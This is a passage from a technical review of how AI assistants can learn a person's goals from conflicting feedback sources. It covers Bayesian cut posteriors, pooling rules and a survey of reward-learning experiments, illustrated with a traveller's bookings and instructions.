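Sometimes a developer suspects a model but doesn't know how to repair it. Statisticians can then stop the suspect source from influencing the goal while still using it for other purposes. Let g be Alice's goal and h her booking habits, such as the weight she gives to tomorrow. Given her words e₁ and her bookings e₂, ordinary Bayesian inference leads to

P(g, h | e₁, e₂) = P(g | e₁, e₂) · P(h | e₂, g)

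The cut posterior replaces P(g | e₁, e₂) with P(g | e₁):

P_cut(g, h) = P(g | e₁) · P(h | e₂, g)

In the example, Alice's complaint alone sets the probability of the higher cost of tiredness at 0.8, and her bookings can't change that. But the bookings show that if the cost is three points, she is almost certainly short-sighted. The assistant can use this to predict what she would book for herself and to decide when to remind her about the next day. A cut works like the expert rule for inferring the goal, but the bookings still inform everything else.

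*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2023) discusses a medical example that combines surveys of human papillomavirus infection in 13 countries with data on cervical cancer. A poor model of the link between infection and cancer distorted the estimated infection rates, although the surveys had measured these directly. With a cut, only the surveys determined the infection rates.

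A cut can also discard useful information. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, therefore reduce a source's influence by degrees. Their method first learns the goal along with a temporary copy of the habits, h′:

P_η(g, h′ | e₁, e₂) ∝ P(e₁ | g) · P(e₂ | g, h′)^η · P(g, h′)

It then discards h′ and re-estimates the habits from P(h | e₂, g), using the full likelihood of the bookings. Setting η = 0 gives the cut posterior, and η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Here the exponent on the bookings' likelihood weakens only their effect on the goal, whereas it would normally weaken their effect on the habits too.

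Carmona and Nicholls choose the η whose posterior best predicts new data. This makes sense for prediction but is risky when the aim is to learn someone's goals. An assistant that scores itself on Alice's future bookings may choose a high η because her bookings predict her biases well. *Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors* (Carmona and Nicholls, 2022) extends the method to many suspect sources at once, including an example with 30 possible cuts, so that an analyst can search for the faulty sources.

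### When a partial cut does better

A partial cut trades bias against variance. Suppose Alice's words give an unbiased estimate of the penalty for tiredness, with an error variance of 1. Her bookings have an error variance of 0.25 but are off by 1.25 points on average. Using the words alone gives a mean squared error of 1. Multiplying the evidence from both sources gives the words a weight of 0.2 and the bookings 0.8. This lowers the variance to 0.2 but introduces a bias of one point, so the mean squared error rises to 1.2. An average that puts 0.56 on the words-only estimate and 0.44 on the combined one has a mean squared error of 0.64.

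Frazier and Nott build on this trade-off with a linear pool of the two posteriors for the goal:

P(g) = (1 − ω) · P_cut(g) + ω · P_full(g)

The assistant doesn't know the bias, so they set ω from the distance between the two estimates. With a single unknown,

ω = (variance of the cut posterior − variance of the full posterior) / (difference between their means)²

with a maximum of 1. Using the variances above, a difference of one point gives ω = 0.8, and a difference of ten points gives 0.008. A large conflict therefore removes nearly all of the suspect source's influence.

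Frazier and Nott prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, this pool's expected loss, which includes both bias and variance, is never higher than the cut posterior's. It is also lower than the full posterior's when the bias is large enough. If the suspect model is badly wrong, the pool converges to the cut posterior. One version of the theorem requires at least three unknown quantities, so it would not apply if the penalty for Alice's tiredness were the only unknown.

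They also simulated 100 groups of observations, including one outlier group that the model didn't allow for. With ten observations per group, the risk was 0.030 for the pool, 0.036 for the cut posterior and 0.047 for the full posterior. With five observations per group and a bigger outlier, the full posterior's risk was more than 800 times that of the cut posterior, and the pool did as well as the cut posterior.

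These methods assume that somebody knows which source is sound, and choosing what to cut is a normative assumption. If Alice complains about night flights only to sound hard-working, cutting out her bookings removes the evidence that could have corrected the mistake of taking her complaints at face value.

### Learning the link from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid specifying a model of choice by starting with examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. One neural network condenses several pieces of behaviour into a short code, and another uses the code to predict the reward of any situation. The researchers prove that with enough examples, the method does as well as Bayes' rule would with the correct model. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

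The method requires people to make choices in the same way in training and in use. This condition is hard to meet for Alice's assistant, because volunteers who book for an imaginary traveller with known tastes may plan more sensibly than she does for herself. The method also can't separate goals that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose half of the training travellers who book the night flight 71% of the time lose 0.6 points to tiredness, and the other half lose 3. The network learns by minimising squared error, so it would predict the average, 1.8 points, which is wrong for all of them.

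*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of choice with a limit on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best behaviour. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. It makes no difference whether a person falls short through carelessness or short-sightedness. If Alice's true penalty for tiredness is three points, her bookings lose her 1.4 points a trip on average. A limit of 1.5 points allows for this, but a limit of 0.5 would rule out any penalty above 1.7 points, including the true one. Kim and colleagues prove that several imperfect demonstrators can together narrow the set of reward functions as much as an optimal one would, if they cover enough different behaviour and the limits are right.

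### People who are still learning

Alice's bookings and words may also conflict because she has changed her mind. On her first trips, she may have tried night flights to find out whether she could sleep on them. A model in which her way of choosing never changes treats those experiments as evidence that she prefers night flights.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone who is still learning. One version assumes only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. But no method can guarantee learning how much better that option is than the others. For example, if someone has settled on day flights, the observer can't tell whether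 a day flight is worth $10 or $200 more to them than the alternative.

In another version, the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using an estimate of the rewards that becomes more accurate over time. Because the person keeps making informative mistakes, the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the person takes each option. The study guarantees this only for learning from behaviour, without rankings or instructions. It suggests that Alice's assistant should give her early bookings less weight than her recent ones before treating a conflict between her bookings and her words as a bias.

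### When there may be no single goal

All these remedies assume that Alice's sources reflect one goal, which may not be true. If an irrelevant number can change what people will pay, and the order of questions can change what they say they value, some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them.

The assistant can include this possibility as another hypothesis. Suppose that either one goal lies behind both sources, or each source reflects its own goal, drawn independently from the same prior. The evidence for one goal over two is then

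P(e₁, e₂ | one goal) / P(e₁, e₂ | two goals) = Σ P₁(r) · P₂(r) / p(r)

Multiplicative pooling rescales its result by dividing by a sum, and this sum is also evidence about whether the sources reflect one goal or two. In the original example, where Alice's bookings conflict with her instructions, the sum is 0.27, which favours two goals by 3.7 to 1. If both sources had given the bookings' probabilities, it would have been 2.2, which favours one goal. An assistant that was 90% sure that there was a single goal would still be 71% sure after seeing Alice's conflict. A low sum doesn't prove that there are two goals, because a single goal and one worthless source would produce the same conflict.

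If Alice really wants one thing when she books and another when she reflects, better modelling can't reveal which goal to act on. That requires deciding which one should have authority over her travel. The assistant can ask her, but if she has no settled preference, the way it asks may determine the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about a similar problem in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then takes their purchases as proof that they like the product.

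## What experiments with combined feedback have found

Most experiments on combined feedback assume that every source reflects the same goal. They test whether a system that learns from several sources does better than one that learns from the best source alone. The combined system can do better because the sources cover different parts of the goal, so a positive result doesn't show that it handles conflict well.

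### Atari games and a robot arm

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agents first imitated an expert player. Annotators then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each less than two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward function from up to 6,800 of these comparisons. The demonstrations guided behaviour and the comparisons determined the reward function, so the two were never pooled as evidence about the goal. One variant came closer to multiplying the evidence, because it supplemented the annotators' comparisons with automatic ones that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the agent's early play.

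The combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games and clearly beat comparisons alone in four. In two of those four, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents with only comparisons made no progress because random exploration rarely produced anything worth comparing. Part of the benefit therefore came from demonstrations showing the agent where to go rather than from better information about the goal.

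Adding a source of feedback could also hurt performance. In Enduro, demonstrations lowered the score because the expert played relatively badly. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation unless the system also used the automatic labels.

Most of the comparisons came from a program that judged clips by the game score. When human contractors replaced it, results were clearly worse in three games and better in one. Results were worse in Montezuma's Revenge partly because the contractors penalised the character's death, which the score does not. The evaluation counted this as an error, although it may have been what the contractors wanted. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and the learned reward function then trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. They seem to have judged what would help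 the agent learn instead of which outcome was better, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not account for this.

DemPref, the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, is much closer to multiplicative pooling. It multiplies the likelihoods of demonstrations and comparisons, but assumes that demonstrations are far noisier, with a β of 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. In simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons recovered the goal as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. With the arm, three demonstrations did worse than one, but better than none. The paper attributes this to poorer demonstrations on a harder task. When β is fixed, each extra bad demonstration makes the system more confident in the wrong goal.

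In a study with a real robot arm, 15 people preferred the result of one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the result of five demonstrations. Many of them struggled to steer the arm, so their demonstrations probably conflicted with what they wanted. Nobody in the study trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the results can't show whether the demonstration helped.

### Averaging six reward models

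In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of six types of feedback. These were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that give a value to a cluster of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such clusters. The ten test environments included simulated walking robots and highway driving. In the simplest ensemble, the agent's reward at each step was the average of the six models' predictions. Another version gave more weight to less uncertain predictions.

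Both versions combine best guesses about rewards, not whole beliefs. But if each prediction is the expected reward under that source's belief, the simple average is also the expected reward under a linear pool with equal weights. An agent that maximises this expected reward would therefore behave as if it had pooled the beliefs linearly.

The weighted average is closer than the simple average to the result of multiplying the models' beliefs. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another predicts 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The simple average is 3. If the ensemble weights each prediction by one over its standard deviation, the average is 2. Multiplying the two beliefs, assuming they are Gaussian and the prior is flat, would weight each prediction by one over its variance and give 1.2.

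The ensemble of all six feedback types matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On Walker2d, another simulated robot, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a selected subset of types works better than all six.

Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward function's correlation with the true one was a poor predictor of how well the resulting agent performed. On a simulated humanoid, some agents performed nearly as well as an expert even though their reward functions correlated only weakly with the true one. So a good score in the training environment does not show that the system recovered the goal.

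### Turning all feedback into partial orderings

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, propose LEOPARD, a method that translates all feedback into partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others without ranking every pair. A comparison orders two trajectories. A demonstration ranks above all the agent's own trajectories, and a negative demonstration, which shows what not to do, ranks below them. For each trajectory, LEOPARD calculates the Boltzmann probability of choosing it from a set containing that trajectory and everything ranked below it. It then multiplies these probabilities.

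Suppose Alice books one flight as a good example and marks another as a bad one, and the assistant has tried two flights of its own. The likelihood multiplies the probability of choosing her booking from all four flights by the probabilities of choosing each of the assistant's flights over the bad one. If the reward function scores her booking 2, the assistant's flights 1 and the bad flight 0, and β is 1, the product is 0.53 · 0.73 · 0.73 = 0.29. If it scores all four flights equally, the product is 0.06.

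This is the product of likelihoods that multiplicative pooling would produce, but LEOPARD keeps only the best-fitting reward function, so the agent has no measure of how uncertain it should be. The method also rescales each source's contribution during training and adds a penalty for rewards that change abruptly. Another weakness is that it assumes demonstrations are better than anything the agent will do. If the agent overtakes the demonstrator, as agents did in Enduro, honest comparisons will contradict that assumption.

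LEOPARD clearly beat two other methods that use both demonstrations and comparisons. On HalfCheetah, it reached a true reward of 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the better of the two, which learned from demonstrations and then from comparisons. Its advantage over learning from a single type of feedback is much less clear. The table shows the average final reward over 16 runs. Each mixture used less of each type of feedback than the runs that used only one type.

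| Feedback given to LEOPARD | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| The same plus negative demonstrations | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Combining comparisons with demonstrations did better than demonstrations alone in two environments and worse in the other two, but none of the four differences reached two standard errors. Adding negative demonstrations to the mixture substantially lowered the reward on HalfCheetah and Ant.

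The feedback in Cliff Walking conflicted mildly because the simulated teacher compared clips partly by how close the agent was to the goal, which the true reward function ignores. Training on comparisons alone produced about the same score as an agent that never reaches the goal, but adding comparisons to demonstrations did no visible harm.

### One likelihood for each type of feedback

MAVRL, Baur and colleagues' method, comes closest to the first view. A neural network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the reward of each action in each situation. Training adds the expected log-likelihoods of comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, which corresponds to multiplying their likelihoods. The method assumes that a rating depends on which of several intervals the trajectory's total reward falls into after noise is added, and that a stop becomes more likely as the agent's recent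 losses add up.

As written, though, the training objective averages the log-likelihood within each type. In the grid-world tests, the system received 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. With averaging, the single demonstration has the same weight as all 64 comparisons together, whereas exact multiplication would count each comparison in full. Averaging is therefore a choice of weights, although the researchers present the absence of hand-set weights between types as an advantage. Their search over settings includes an importance-weighting option that may correct for the averaging. The Gaussian belief is also an approximation, and because it has only one peak, it can't represent two conflicting answers about a reward as separate possibilities.

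In the main test, the combined system learned from more data than the single-type systems because it had all of their feedback. Another test gave every system the same total number of pieces of feedback and tuned how to divide them. In the table, a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward function scores 100.

| Environment | Best single type, main test | All four types, main test | Best single type, equal budget | All four types, equal budget |
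|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

Combining feedback types beat using any one alone on the three grids in Baur and colleagues' main test, but on LunarLander, demonstrations alone did much better than the combination. Their plain-language summary leaves out this exception, and in it they write that combining types was reliably better. With equal budgets, all four types together never clearly beat the best single type. Some pairs did help; demonstrations and ratings together, for example, scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse one.

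A low score did not always mean a worse estimate of the goal. On the trap grid with equal budgets, the reward function learned from all four feedback types was closer to the true one than any other learned reward function, but the resulting agent scored only 46.3.

Baur and colleagues also compared MAVRL with averaging separately trained reward models. Averaging scored 94 on the sparse grid, 55 on the cliff grid, 47 on the trap grid and 60 on LunarLander. MAVRL scored 100, 100, 95 and 94 on these in the main test. They attribute the difference partly to the separately trained models having different reward scales. This is evidence against averaging raw reward functions, but only weak evidence about averaging beliefs, because a linear or geometric pool would keep each source's uncertainty.

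In their most informative test, they made the demonstrations almost random (β = 0.1) while the system still assumed β = 10. The combined system's score fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid and to 50 on the sparse grid. A system with only comparisons and ratings had scored 92 and 82 on the same grids. Ignoring the demonstrations would therefore have worked better than multiplying them in with the wrong β, but that would have required identifying which source to ignore. When they corrupted any one of the other three feedback types instead, the combined system kept at least 90% of its score on both grids.

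### When comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations

These experiments use small amounts of feedback, and the best source can change as the amount grows. Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity about the goal than unlimited demonstrations, but five demonstrations left less ambiguity than five comparisons.

Suppose an hour is worth $2 to Alice and she chooses among the four earlier flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. She books the $6 flight, which shows that she values an hour at between $1.33 and $3. More bookings from the same list don't narrow this range. But if the assistant asks her to compare the $2 and $9 flights, she picks the $9 one, which raises the lower limit to $1.75.

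The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people never make mistakes, and that the teacher can compare any two trajectories. Even then, unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the goal ambiguous in another. Which type of feedback works better can also depend on which questions the system asks. In a grid world with lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons when the researchers chose the feedback at random, because random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

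Under these assumptions, every answer is consistent with the true reward function, so the sources can't conflict and more feedback can only remove wrong candidates. The result can help in deciding how to collect feedback, but it doesn't cover what an assistant should do when Alice's sources disagree.

### Language models and contradictory people

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, apply joint learning to language models and simulated robots. They fit a single reward function to both kinds of evidence by maximising

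w · L_demonstrations + L_comparisons

where each L is an average log-likelihood. With 1,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, setting w to 0.1 reproduces the product of the likelihoods, because it restores the number of observations behind each average. A different w works like an exponent on the demonstrations. Setting w to 0 gives the usual method, which learns the reward function from comparisons alone. Li and colleagues report that joint learning beat existing methods by large margins, especially when one kind of data was scarce or poor. This supports letting demonstrations influence the reward function, but it doesn't test multiplication against other pooling rules.

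*Masked IRL* (2025) combines instructions with demonstrations for robots and uses each to resolve ambiguity in the other. Each source mainly supplies information the other lacks, as words and actions did in the puzzle experiments by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

Real people give contradictory feedback. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of individual language-model answers and, separately, comparisons between pairs of the same answers. The ratings implied a different verdict from the comparison in 58% of 500 cases judged by humans and 59.4% of 42,000 cases judged by GPT-3.5. These figures overstate direct contradiction because they include cases in which two answers had equal ratings but one won the comparison. Some of the disagreement is noise, since a human annotator agreed with the majority of three others on only 62.7% of comparisons. But people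 also seemed to apply different standards to the two tasks, favouring denser answers when rating them individually and more accurate answers when comparing them.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system led it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained system led by 4 points and the rating-trained system by 5. So which source seems better depends on whether the evaluation uses ratings or comparisons. The study did not test a combination of the two.

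Ratings alone can be hard to interpret. In a study with eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. Agents trained with simulated ratings performed slightly better than those trained with human ratings.

### Why simulated feedback favours multiplication

In the main MAVRL tests, a program generated each type of feedback from essentially the same formula that the system used to interpret it. For example, Boltzmann-rational agents gave the demonstrations, and the Bradley–Terry formula produced the comparisons. The simulated comparisons for LEOPARD and DemPref also came from the choice formula that each method fits, but the demonstrations came from agents or planners trying to do as well as possible. Metz and colleagues calculated ratings, comparisons and both kinds of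 description from the true reward function, and took demonstrations and corrections from expert agents. They added no noise in their main tests.

If the likelihoods are correct and the sources' errors are independent given the goal, Bayes' rule gives the best possible belief on average by multiplying the likelihoods. Another pooling rule can then do better only by luck or because the system approximates the product badly. Tests under these conditions can show that an algorithm works and that its sources complement each other, but not that multiplication is the right rule for real people.

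Adding random noise to the feedback doesn't solve this problem if the system knows how much noise to expect. The corrupted-feedback tests are more demanding because the system assumes the wrong amount of noise. But the random demonstrations in these tests don't consistently favour a different goal, the way Alice's bookings may favour night flights because of her employer's rules.

The experiments with people have other limits. Ghosal and colleagues assigned their participants known goals, so there were no private goals for the sources to misrepresent. The cooking experiment included real conflicts but no people. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's choices conflicted with their prompts, but the researchers compared the sources and the models' responses rather than pooling rules.

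### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments compares linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling on the same beliefs. A researcher could do so by recruiting travellers who have both a booking history and written instructions, calculating one posterior from each source, and giving every rule the same posteriors and prior. The researcher would set any weights using a separate group of travellers and include the two expert rules, since combining sources is only worthwhile if it beats the better source alone. Every system should also receive the same total amount of feedback.

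Success should be measured independently of both the bookings and the instructions. Testing predictions of future bookings would favour the bookings, and asking for new instructions would favour the instructions. One alternative is to let people take the flights and later ask whether they would choose them again. Their answers could still be biased, but they would reflect experience of the outcome.

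The comparison should include travellers whose sources agree and some whose sources conflict. It should also vary whether the sources share evidence, because geometric pooling suits shared evidence and multiplicative pooling suits separate evidence.

Scoring only the chosen flight could hide differences between the rules. With two Gaussian beliefs and a flat prior, equal-weight geometric pooling and multiplicative pooling give the same mean, so an assistant that maximises expected reward books the same flight under both. The researcher should therefore also score the probabilities, for example by taking the logarithm of the probability each rule gave to the traveller's true goal.

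Suppose many travellers have exactly Alice's conflict. Some want both low fares and no night flights, and the rest want only one. Linear pooling assigns a probability of 0.18 to wanting both and 0.37 to each single wish, while multiplicative pooling assigns 0.48 to wanting both and 0.21 to each single wish. Linear pooling has the best logarithmic score if fewer than about 36% of these travellers want both, and multiplicative pooling has the best if more do. Geometric pooling never scores best in this example. Researchers can't learn the real percentage by simulating travellers, because they have to choose the percentage in the simulation themselves.
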